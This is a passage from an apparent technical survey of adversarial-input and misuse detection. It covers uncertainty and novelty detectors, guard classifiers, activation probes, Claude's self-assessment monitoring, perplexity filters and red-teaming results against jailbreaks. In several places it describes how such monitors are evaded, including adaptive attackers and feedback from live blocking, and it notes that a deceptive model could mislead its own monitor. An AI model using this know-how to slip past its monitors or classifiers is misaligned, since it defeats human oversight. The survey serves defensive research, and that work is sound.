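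The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of distance from the manifold. Distance between pixels is a poor guide, since shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes most of its pixel values but hardly changes the picture. The indirect evidence is mixed. USAD distinguished batches of altered photographs from batches of natural ones, so the two distributions differ, but a difference across fifty images doesn't show that any single image is far from natural data. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, altered photographs usually got a more normal kernel density score than the originals. The first premise is probably true only in the weak sense that altered images differ from natural ones in some way.

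### Mutual information against entropy

The second premise depends on the model, since some networks become certain far from their training data. Smith and Gal mostly took the premise as given and asked which measure of uncertainty to use. Predictive entropy should be high for an image off the data manifold, but it is also high for a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, which would cause a false alarm. Mutual information should be low for the ambiguous digit and so avoid that false alarm.

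They tested this by blending pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. The first averaged the pixels, which produces two overlaid digits unlike anything in the training set. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Averaging the numbers for two digits produces a plausible but ambiguous digit. Across 3,000 pairs, entropy did not separate the two kinds of blend, while mutual information was clearly higher for the overlaid digits. This is good evidence that mutual information responds to strange images, but the blends were not designed to fool the network.

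Smith and Gal also explained why an older and cruder score had worked fairly well. Several detectors simply measured how much the softmax probabilities varied between dropout runs. If p_ic is the probability of class c in run i, the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information is

I ≈ Σ_c Var_i(p_ic)

For two runs that give 60/40 and 40/60, the variance term and the mutual information are both 0.020 (using natural logarithms). For 99/1 and 1/99, they are 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, so the approximation is looser, but both are high.

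They tested real attacks on a network that classifies photographs as cats or dogs, running it 20 times with dropout on each photograph. They compared altered photographs with a mixture of ordinary and noisy ones. Mutual information had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.73 against two attacks that adjust the image in many small steps, but only between 0.53 and 0.56, little better than chance, against a single-step attack.

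Predictive entropy did much worse, with an AUROC between 0.05 and 0.07 against the many-step attacks, because the network was nearly always more certain about altered photographs than about the others. Flagging unusually *low* entropy would have given an AUROC of at least 0.93, far better than mutual information. But this signal probably exists only because the attacks kept altering the photographs after the label had changed. An attacker who stopped earlier would produce an ordinary level of confidence.

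Smith and Gal concluded that dropout makes networks harder to attack, though still far from secure. The cats-and-dogs results don't fit this conclusion well, because the many-step attacks changed the label more often with dropout on (90–92%) than with it off (74–76%).

### Confident gaps, and an early detector

To see where dropout gives misleadingly low uncertainty, Smith and Gal compressed images of digits to two numbers each, so that every point on a plane corresponded to an image. They then converted points from across the plane back into images and measured the network's uncertainty about each. The uncertainty seemed sensible near the training digits, but in some regions further away the network was confident about nonsense images, including a blob it labelled as a 2.

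An attacker needs to reach only one such gap. Smith and Gal attributed the gaps to dropout exploring small variations on a single trained solution, and suggested combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points. A small ensemble closed some of the gaps on the map. They presented this improvement as a visual impression and left tests against attacks to later work.

The detector that Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017 used both premises by combining their kernel density score with the variance between dropout runs. In 2018, Smith and Gal described the dropout part as a partial exception to the failures Carlini and Wagner had found. The exception was small, because Carlini and Wagner's second attack had evaded that part too.

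These detectors are now mainly of historical interest. Later researchers asked, more generally, how far an attacker can move the uncertainty estimate.

### Raising and lowering uncertainty

A network computes its uncertainty from the input, just as it computes the label, so anyone who can alter the input can try to alter both. An attacker might lower the uncertainty so that a wrong answer passes the threshold, or raise it so that the system rejects inputs it would have handled correctly.

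Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, give the example of a hospital system that uses uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data is sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker who raises the uncertainty for every patient could overload the hospital with unnecessary tests, without knowing any of the correct diagnoses. They credit Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) with the first attack on uncertainty, which made correct answers look doubtful and wrong ones look certain without changing any predicted label. Attackers can also use uncertainty to choose which parts of an image to alter. Dia and colleagues did this and fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier just as reliably while changing 55% of the image instead of 87%.

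Ledda and colleagues measure a network's exposure by its *uncertainty span*. If H is the entropy of the prediction and the attacker can make any change δ up to size ε, the span for an input x is

span(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of H(x + δ) − min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of H(x + δ)

A span of zero would mean that the attacker cannot affect the uncertainty at all.

They asked whether *adversarial training*, the standard defence against wrong labels, also reduces this span. It trains a network on the most damaging altered versions of its training images. Their analysis of the two-class case predicts that it should help, because it makes the network less confident. If the true probability of a class is z and the attacker can shift the output by β, the best output for the network is

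α = z − β(2z − 1)

For example, with z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the network should output 0.82. An attacker who wants to lower the uncertainty must then move the output further. To raise the uncertainty to its maximum, an attacker must reach the boundary between the classes, which adversarial training already makes difficult. The analysis assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between attacker and defender, so it is only a rough guide to real networks.

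The experiments covered 15 adversarially trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, with colour values changed by up to 8/255 and 4/255 respectively. On CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.30, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92. This range excludes one classifier whose low figure may be misleading, because its design is known to defeat the kind of attack used. On ImageNet, where the maximum entropy is 6.91, the average span ranged from 1.35 to 2.27.

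An attacker can therefore still change the uncertainty of these networks substantially. The comparison with undefended networks comes mostly from a separate test on networks that label every pixel of an image. In that test, the maximum entropy was 3.04. The average span was 0.25 for an adversarially trained network and 2.64 for an undefended one, so an attacker could set the undefended network's uncertainty almost anywhere. The two networks had different designs, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

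Resistance to wrong labels did not reliably predict resistance here. The classifier with the best robust accuracy (71%) had a small span of 0.37, but another with fairly high robust accuracy (64%) had the largest span.

The lower confidence can also make a system reject many correct answers. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier classified 93% of unaltered images correctly, but its confidence was about 27 percentage points lower than its accuracy. Attacks changed that gap to 19 points in one direction and 34 in the other. An engineer who adds adversarial training to an existing system would have to choose a new rejection threshold to avoid this problem.

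None of these tests measured epistemic uncertainty, because the available robust networks are single networks with no ensemble or dropout to estimate it from. According to Ledda and colleagues, only their earlier work had examined epistemic uncertainty under such attacks. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether the original argument would hold with better epistemic estimates.

### Novelty detectors under attack

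Using novelty scores to detect manipulation relies on a similar assumption, that an altered image will look unfamiliar. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested this assumption on 16 detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark, all of which work with an already trained classifier. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so they represent an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

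The table gives the AUROC of seven of the detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. PGD is an attack that takes many steps, while FGSM takes one, and both are limited to changes of 4/255. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The patch attack can change the pixels in a 60-by-60 square by any amount.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
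| Top softmax probability | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| ReAct (clipping) | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Gram | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

An AUROC of 0.001 means that almost every PGD image had an energy score indicating greater familiarity than almost every ordinary photograph. Smith and Gal found a less extreme version of this pattern with entropy. PGD keeps pushing the image towards a wrong class, which produces a very large logit, and a large logit shifts the energy score towards familiarity.

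Reversing the score would catch these images but miss DeepFool's. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the network with low confidence, and the unreversed score detects its images slightly better than chance. Flagging both extremes would still miss images that an attacker had designed to produce ordinary confidence.

The Mahalanobis distance is the exception. It detected PGD almost perfectly, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to its accounting for how features vary together. Yet it was no better than chance against DeepFool, and it was the weakest of the compared scores at recognising new classes on ImageNet in *OpenOOD v1.5*. The attacks it detected were also not designed to keep the features normal, and Tramèr's check of older claims for this detector gives good reason to doubt that it would work against an adaptive attacker.

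Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate against attacks. They suggest that designers of novelty detectors should at least test against strong standard attacks, even if the detectors are not meant to handle adaptive attackers. That seems a reasonable minimum. A detector that rates attacks as *more* familiar than real photographs could falsely reassure an operator, and a standard test is enough to reveal this flaw.

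### Novel inputs that someone has altered

An attacker who alters a novel input is targeting the detector itself, so its designers cannot dismiss the attack as a problem for the classifier. Ledda and colleagues report that in undefended networks, even a small change can give a novel image a lower uncertainty score than any familiar one.

They tested whether adversarial training prevents this, using six of their CIFAR-10 classifiers with entropy as the novelty score. The novel images came from ten CIFAR-100 classes that look similar to the known classes. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84 before the images were altered. With changes of up to 8/255, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the classifiers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, these five accepted 51–60% of the novel images before alteration and 69–78% after.

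The sixth classifier had the best AUROC before the attack, 0.84, and by far the worst after it, 0.35. It accepted every altered novel image at the usual threshold. It also had the largest uncertainty span, so the span predicted this failure even though the ordinary novelty test did not.

The attack had less effect when the novel images were handwritten digits, but mostly because five of the six classifiers were already poor at detecting that the digits were novel. Their AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.78 before the attack and between 0.54 and 0.75 after it. The sixth classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. The classifier that best resists the attack on one kind of novel image can therefore be the least resistant on another.

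Some detectors are trained partly on altered novel images. Lorenz and colleagues list several, including ALOE, ATOM and ADT, and credit ADT with large improvements over earlier methods. But this training takes a lot of computation, and most of these methods have published results only for small images such as those in CIFAR-10. Lorenz and colleagues also note that ordinary adversarial training protects familiar inputs fairly well but protects altered novel ones much less. This fits the results above, since none of the training images belonged to the new classes.

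### One score for errors, novelty and attacks

Operators cannot predict which kind of problem input a deployed system will receive, so a single score that detects every kind is appealing. Karunanayake and colleagues argue that one mechanism is also easier to maintain and needs less computation than two. Their definition of this goal, which they call *unified robustness*, includes novel inputs and adversarial inputs that target the classifier, but not inputs that target the detector. A method can therefore meet the definition without being tested against an adaptive attacker.

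Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, propose a score called MACS, which compares a network's internal processing with what is typical for the class it predicts. It works as follows:

1. For each of several layers, MACS compresses the input to that layer into a short list of numbers.
2. It assigns this list to clusters found in the training data. From how often each cluster occurred with each class, it estimates the class probabilities at that layer.
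3. It places the estimates for all the layers side by side to form a map.
4. It measures the cosine similarity between this map and the average map of training images that the network confidently and correctly assigned to the predicted class.

If the network labels an image "bus" while its middle layers contain patterns typical of trains, the similarity is low and the image is suspicious. The method needs no examples of attacks or novel images.

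Capelli and colleagues tested it on two classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. The table shows the share of problem inputs accepted with ViT-B/16, the newer classifier, when the threshold was set to accept 95% of correctly classified images. BIM is another many-step attack, and CW, like DeepFool, changes the input just enough to change the label.

| Problem input | MACS | Top softmax probability | Feature squeezing |
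|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 55% | 57% | 75% |
| House numbers | 34% | 34% | 20% |
| Photographs of places | 40% | 49% | 51% |
| BIM | 51% | 69% | 37% |
| PGD | 53% | 71% | 48% |
| CW | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| DeepFool | 23% | 30% | 43% |

MACS is consistently at least as good as the top softmax probability here, and its results vary less across the rows than those of feature squeezing. MACS adds slightly less than the time of one extra run of ViT-B/16, while the version of feature squeezing tested here takes about 180 times as long as a run. But MACS still accepts about half of the ordinary errors and half of the many-step attacks. The top softmax probability was also better at catching ordinary errors when measured by AUROC, scoring 0.90 against 0.87 for MACS.

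All four attacks targeted only the classifier. Capelli and colleagues argue that scores based on internal activations are more robust by design, because an attack that produces a confident wrong label still leaves traces in earlier layers. That may hold when the attacker ignores those layers. But in 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded a detector that used intermediate layers by including the detector in their attack. Capelli and colleagues report no published test of this kind on MACS, so its resistance to an attacker who knows about it is unknown.

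*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) combines three components. A discriminator learns to recognise clean images and five families of attack. A second component makes ten randomly flipped, blurred or otherwise altered copies of the image and measures how much the classifier's labels, features and entropy vary across them. An evidential network then turns these measurements into a decision and an uncertainty estimate.

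On small ImageNet photographs, the AUROC was 0.96 for FGSM, 0.94 for PGD, 0.91 for patches, 0.89 for functional attacks (which change properties such as texture) and 0.88 for geometric attacks such as rotations. Replacing the evidential output with an ordinary softmax lowered the overall AUROC from 0.92 to 0.86, so the uncertainty estimate seems to contribute to detection.

The discriminator trained on these same five families, and the results on other attacks were lower. AEGIS had an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.86 against CW, DeepFool and AutoAttack (a standard collection of strong attacks), and 0.87 against a combination of PGD with rotation and scaling. Boughdiri and colleagues call this combination a "zero-day" attack, meaning one the detector has never seen, but both of its components were in the training data. The AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 for attacks built against other classifiers.

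The paper also leaves unclear how the evidential network learned to distinguish attacks. The network sorts inputs into clean images and five kinds of attack, but the paper describes training it only on clean images.

Boughdiri and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the classifier, but they did not test any attacks designed to evade AEGIS itself. They suggest using its uncertainty to reject out-of-distribution inputs, but did not test it on any new classes. An engineer could reasonably consider AEGIS as a filter for known attacks, provided there is time to run the classifier eleven times per image. Using it to detect novel inputs would require separate evidence.

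## Detecting harmful requests to language models

A plainly worded harmful request may be familiar to a language model and easy for it to answer correctly, so the request would probably get low novelty and uncertainty scores. The detector has to compare the request with a policy instead.

In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) of Scale AI point out that the same tool can protect a network or break into one, and that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. They count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. If a developer changes the policy on which requests to allow, the right decision changes for some requests, and no measure of novelty or uncertainty could detect that change.

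### Classifiers that learn a written policy

Developers usually build a *guard classifier* by training a fairly small language model to output the probability that a text breaks the policy. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the main model generates it, and can stop the generation partway.

Such classifiers need many examples of forbidden and permitted text. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) generates synthetic examples from a written "constitution" that defines the harmful and permitted kinds of content. The researchers also use large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When the policy changes, they can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

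That system had separate input and output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, reports that the system added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. It could also miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. The follow-up replaced both classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which checks the request and then repeatedly checks the answer, as it is generated, together with the request. This still took about 50% more computation than the original pair, because the exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier.

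A *cascade* of classifiers reduces the compute needed for detection. The first classifier uses little compute and screens every exchange, passing only suspicious ones to a better classifier. Its threshold can be low because a flag from the first classifier doesn't cause a refusal. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. The first classifier therefore accounted for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or about 77%, of the total compute, so any further saving had to come mainly from making it more efficient.

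### Probes on internal activations

A *probe* can do the screening without a second language model. As a model processes text, it computes a list of internal values, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these values. If hₜ is the list for token t, and w and b are learned from labelled examples, the estimated probability of harm is

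pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

A single token with a high score could stop a harmless answer, so during training the weighted sums are averaged over 16 consecutive tokens before σ is applied. In use, a running average serves the same purpose. For example, if one token has a sum of 8 and the other fifteen have −4, the average is −3.25 and the probability is 4%, whereas the first token alone would have given more than 99.9%.

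The training labels cause another difficulty, because they apply to whole exchanges and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The training loss therefore gives each position t a weight that grows with its averaged sum z̄ₜ:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. A low score on the harmless opening gets almost no weight and so adds little to the probe's penalty, whereas a single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a lot of weight and adds a large penalty.

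On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did.

Probes can also fail on long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe averages the scores of all tokens, which dilutes a short harmful passage. If 50 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.97, barely different from that of a harmless prompt. Their new designs instead use the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Training on long prompts is another possible solution, but it raised costs more than tenfold.

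The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with a classification prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that used the probe's result when its score was extreme, and sent the 8% of prompts with intermediate scores to Flash, had an even lower error rate, although the error bars are wide. The useful uncertainty here is the detector's uncertainty about whether a request breaks the policy, not the guarded model's uncertainty about its answer. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini.

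### A model's assessment of its own conversation

Anthropic introduced another method that needs little extra computation in October 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, prompting it to assess the conversation. Claude then generates labels for whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation. Because the system has already stored its intermediate results for the conversation, it only has to process the instruction and generate a few more tokens. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation at under 2%. Users do not see the assessment, and it does not become part of the later conversation.

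On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false alarm rate. The stronger classifier was itself a prompted model, and nobody had established which conversations were harmful, so these figures measure agreement between two detectors.

Self-assessment's agreement with a stronger classifier could differ greatly from the share of harmful conversations it catches. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are truly harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them plus 20 harmless ones. Self-assessment then flags 78 of those 100 flagged conversations and 99 of the other 9,900, which matches the published rates. It might have caught as few as 58 or as many as 98 of the 100 truly harmful conversations. Training may also inflate the agreement. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned the task from examples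 written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that a later stage of training rewarded it for giving similar priority scores. Claude would presumably miss the same kinds of harm that Mythos Preview misses.

Reading flagged conversations can reveal a classifier's false alarms, but not the harmful conversations it missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such review, in which Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biology after the fact. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

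How well self-assessment works depends heavily on the model. In a comparison of four model sizes, also reported by 凤凰网, the detection rate at the same false alarm rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of those harms hardly fell. This is an advantage over a classifier that only recognises the categories it was trained on.

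Whatever misled the model into answering may also mislead its self-assessment. The developer O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that small moderation models miss context but are isolated from the prompt that led the main model to comply. Self-assessment works only if the instruction to reflect overrides that prompt's influence.

There is some reason to think that a language model can often recognise a request as harmful even after answering it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that frontier models frequently answer questions that they flag as harmful when asked to classify them. But those models were judging the questions as monitors, which is easier than judging a conversation in which they have already cooperated. Self-assessment would also be an unsafe way to monitor a model's own misconduct, since a model that deceived users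 in its answers could presumably deceive the reviewers too.

Self-assessment did poorly when the researchers used it to block attacks live. According to 凤凰网, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who can see what gets blocked can keep trying. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where the attacker gets no such feedback. Every night the company groups the flags by customer, and it sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. Since June this has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, including a single customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

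Zhang and colleagues present the method as an additional layer to use alongside other classifiers. Analyzing conversations together can also reveal misuse that is not apparent from any single request. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026, does this for customers whose conversations Anthropic does not retain.

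### Cost, delay and independence

| Detector | Added computation | When it can act | Relation to the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 23% in the 2025 system | before and during the answer | separate models |
| Exchange classifier | about 50% more than separate classifiers | before and during the answer | separate model |
| Linear probe | close to zero | while the model processes or generates text | uses the model's activations |
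| Self-assessment | under 2% | after the answer | same model and same conversation |

Separate models can still produce correlated scores. On exchanges from human attackers, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two external classifiers were more correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with those of the small external classifier. All three had been trained on similar data. The external classifiers may have picked up the same weaknesses, while the probe had access to information they lacked. Combining the probe with one external classifier also worked better than combining the two external classifiers, although they chose the best mixture using the test data.

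In the final system, a probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to an external classifier. For those, the system combines the two logits with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. To evade detection, an attacker would have to keep the probe's score below its threshold or keep the combined score low. The external classifier adds no computation to the other 94.5%.

### Where unusual wording helps

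Novelty does help against one kind of manipulated request. Some automated attacks add a string of characters chosen by a search program, and the result often looks like gibberish. A *perplexity filter* runs the prompt through a language model and measures how improbable each token is, given the tokens before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ log pᵢ)

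If every token in a prompt has a probability of 0.1, the prompt's perplexity is 10. If every token has a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity is 10,000, and a filter with a threshold of 1,000 would reject the prompt. But a prompt with 80 tokens of probability 0.1 and 20 of probability 0.0001 has a perplexity of only about 40, so the filter would accept it. Some filters therefore score short stretches of the prompt separately.

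In 2023, Jain and colleagues and Alon and Kamfonas both found that perplexity filters were good at catching garbled attack strings but also rejected some ordinary requests. Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by also considering the prompt's length. Neither version helps much against fluent attacks, and a plainly worded dangerous question may have a lower perplexity than a harmless fragment of code. Checking perplexity takes little compute and adds protection against garbled attacks, but the production systems described above rely on classifying content.

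### Calibration and unfamiliar attacks

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models tend to be overconfident and that their calibration gets worse on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Newer guard models may be better calibrated, but there is little published evidence either way.

Poor calibration does less harm if developers set the threshold by counting alarms on real conversations, as Cunningham and colleagues did. They set three of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the same systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. The rate fell by up to a factor of three, but it could rise on other traffic.

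In August 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration announced a classifier that detected dangerous nuclear conversations with 96% accuracy in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). A single accuracy figure is harder to use than separate error rates because it doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms about, for example, legitimate researchers.

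Performance on unseen attacks is a bigger concern. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on public test prompts and newly written ones. All of them did substantially worse on the new prompts. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, whose overall scores were already lower. Some models may have trained on the public prompts, so their published scores could partly reflect memorization.

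The results for prompts that combine text with images vary even more. *SelfGuard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks as deviations, tested earlier detectors on several new sets of attacks. Here are the AUROCs on three of them:

| Detector | Hades | Ideator, challenge set | SIUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect, 7B | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiddenDetect, 13B | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| JailDAM | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

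The larger version of HiddenDetect was the best of the three on Hades and worse than chance on the other two sets. In SIUO, the text and the image are each harmless alone but unsafe together, so a detector has to assess their combined meaning, and looking for signs of known attacks would not be enough.

Some defences do generalise well. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected components of the model so that it refuses harmful requests, instead of adding a detector. When trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when trained on three families of attack. It also accepted 98.5% of ordinary requests, but its over-refusal rate, measured separately, was 10.3%. In *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), an activation-based detector performed only slightly worse, in most cases, on jailbreaks with unfamiliar goals. These methods may have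 learned features closer to the harm itself, which would carry over to new wording better than the surface features of particular attacks.

### What red-teaming has found

Fixed test sets don't include attackers who adapt to the defence, so developers also pay people to attack their systems, a practice called *red-teaming*. Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" if a single strategy got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

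| System | Computation, compared with separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, but the evidence on security is weaker because the vulnerability counts are so small. If the last system were as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, 198,000 independent attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. This is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and rewards changed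 between the tests.

In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the last system, nobody found a strategy that made it answer all eight questions in that much detail. Nobody in the reward programme had found one for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. One group's failure to break a system is therefore weak evidence that a more skilled group would fail. Kramár and colleagues report that their own probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

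How well a deployed model resists misuse also depends on what it refuses without a detector. Oathout and colleagues tested models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model produced violations 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time and the best two less than 1%. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for jailbreaks that work more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for the latest Claude and GPT models as of August 2026, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For the two susceptible models, expert-guided searches found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random searches.

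Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an automated internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. The comparison covered the company's biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Developers with such a system can retest a classifier after every change without waiting for hundreds of people to attack it again.

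## Setting the threshold for rejecting an input

The best threshold for rejecting an input depends on the cost of a rejection compared with the cost of a wrong answer.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, a rejection costs 5 and a right answer costs nothing, in whatever unit suits the application. If p is the probability that the network's answer is right, accepting the answer costs 100(1 − p) on average. Rejecting it is cheaper when 100(1 − p) > 5, which means p < 0.95. In general, the system should reject when

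p < 1 − (cost of rejecting / cost of an error)

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of rejecting can differ between inputs. If a hospital's specialists review rejected scans at a cost of 5 by day and 20 by night, the threshold should fall from 0.95 to 0.80 at night.

The rule depends only on which side of the threshold p falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, so with a threshold of 0.95 it makes no difference whether p is 0.96 or 0.999. But errors in p around the threshold raise the average cost. If an overconfident network outputs 0.96 for answers that are right 85% of the time, the system accepts them at an average cost of 15, compared with 5 for rejecting them. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*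 (2010) notes that Chow assumed the true probabilities were known. It cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

### Adding the chance that the input is novel

So far, p has assumed that the input is familiar. Let g be the probability that it is novel, and suppose that the network has no correct label for novel inputs, so accepting one always costs 100. The average cost of accepting is then

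100(1 − p)(1 − g) + 100g

With p = 0.99 and g = 0, the expected loss from accepting the input is 1, so the system should accept it. With p = 0.99 and g = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.9 + 10 = 10.9, so the system should reject the input despite being confident. More confidence wouldn't change the decision, because the expected loss would be 10 even with p = 1.

The formula simplifies to 100(1 − p(1 − g)), so the system should reject an input when p(1 − g) is below 0.95. This product is the overall probability that the answer is right, and it resembles the joint score that Aldomà and colleagues proposed. The system can accept an input with p = 0.99 if g is below about 4%, but one with p = 0.96 only if g is below about 1%.

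Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove a more general version. Let r(x) be the expected cost of the network's errors on input x if x is familiar, π the share of novel inputs in the stream, and p_O(x)/p_I(x) how many times likelier x is among novel inputs than among familiar ones. The best rule is to reject when

r(x) + (A − B) × π/(1 − π) × p_O(x)/p_I(x) > C

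where A is the cost of accepting a novel input, B the cost of rejecting one and C the cost of rejecting a familiar one. An uncertainty score estimates the first term, and a novelty score estimates the likelihood ratio in the second.

The two scores are not enough to decide whether to reject an input, because the decision also depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose an image has r(x) = 1 and is ten times as likely among novel inputs as among other inputs, and the costs are still A = 100 and B = C = 5. If 1% of inputs are novel, the left side of the formula is 1 + 95 × 0.0101 × 10 = 10.6, and the system should reject the image. If 0.1% are novel, the left side is about 1.95, and the system should accept it.

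Engineers who don't know π can set limits instead, such as accepting at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones, and then minimise errors on the accepted familiar inputs. Franc and colleagues show that the best score is still a weighted sum of the likelihood ratio and the uncertainty. In a simulation with known distributions, the likelihood ratio alone met those limits with an error rate of 15.7%, and the best weighted sum reduced this to 13.3%. Uncertainty alone could not meet the limits. The ratio and the weighted sum both had an AUROC of 0.88, so AUROC did not reflect the difference in their error rates.

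The gain on real images was much smaller. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 images as the novel inputs, combining nearest-neighbour distance with the top softmax probability gave an error rate of 0.65% on accepted familiar images, compared with 0.67% and 0.68% for the two scores used separately. The combination's AUROC was 0.90, the same as the better of the two scores.

### Why the rule fails against an attacker

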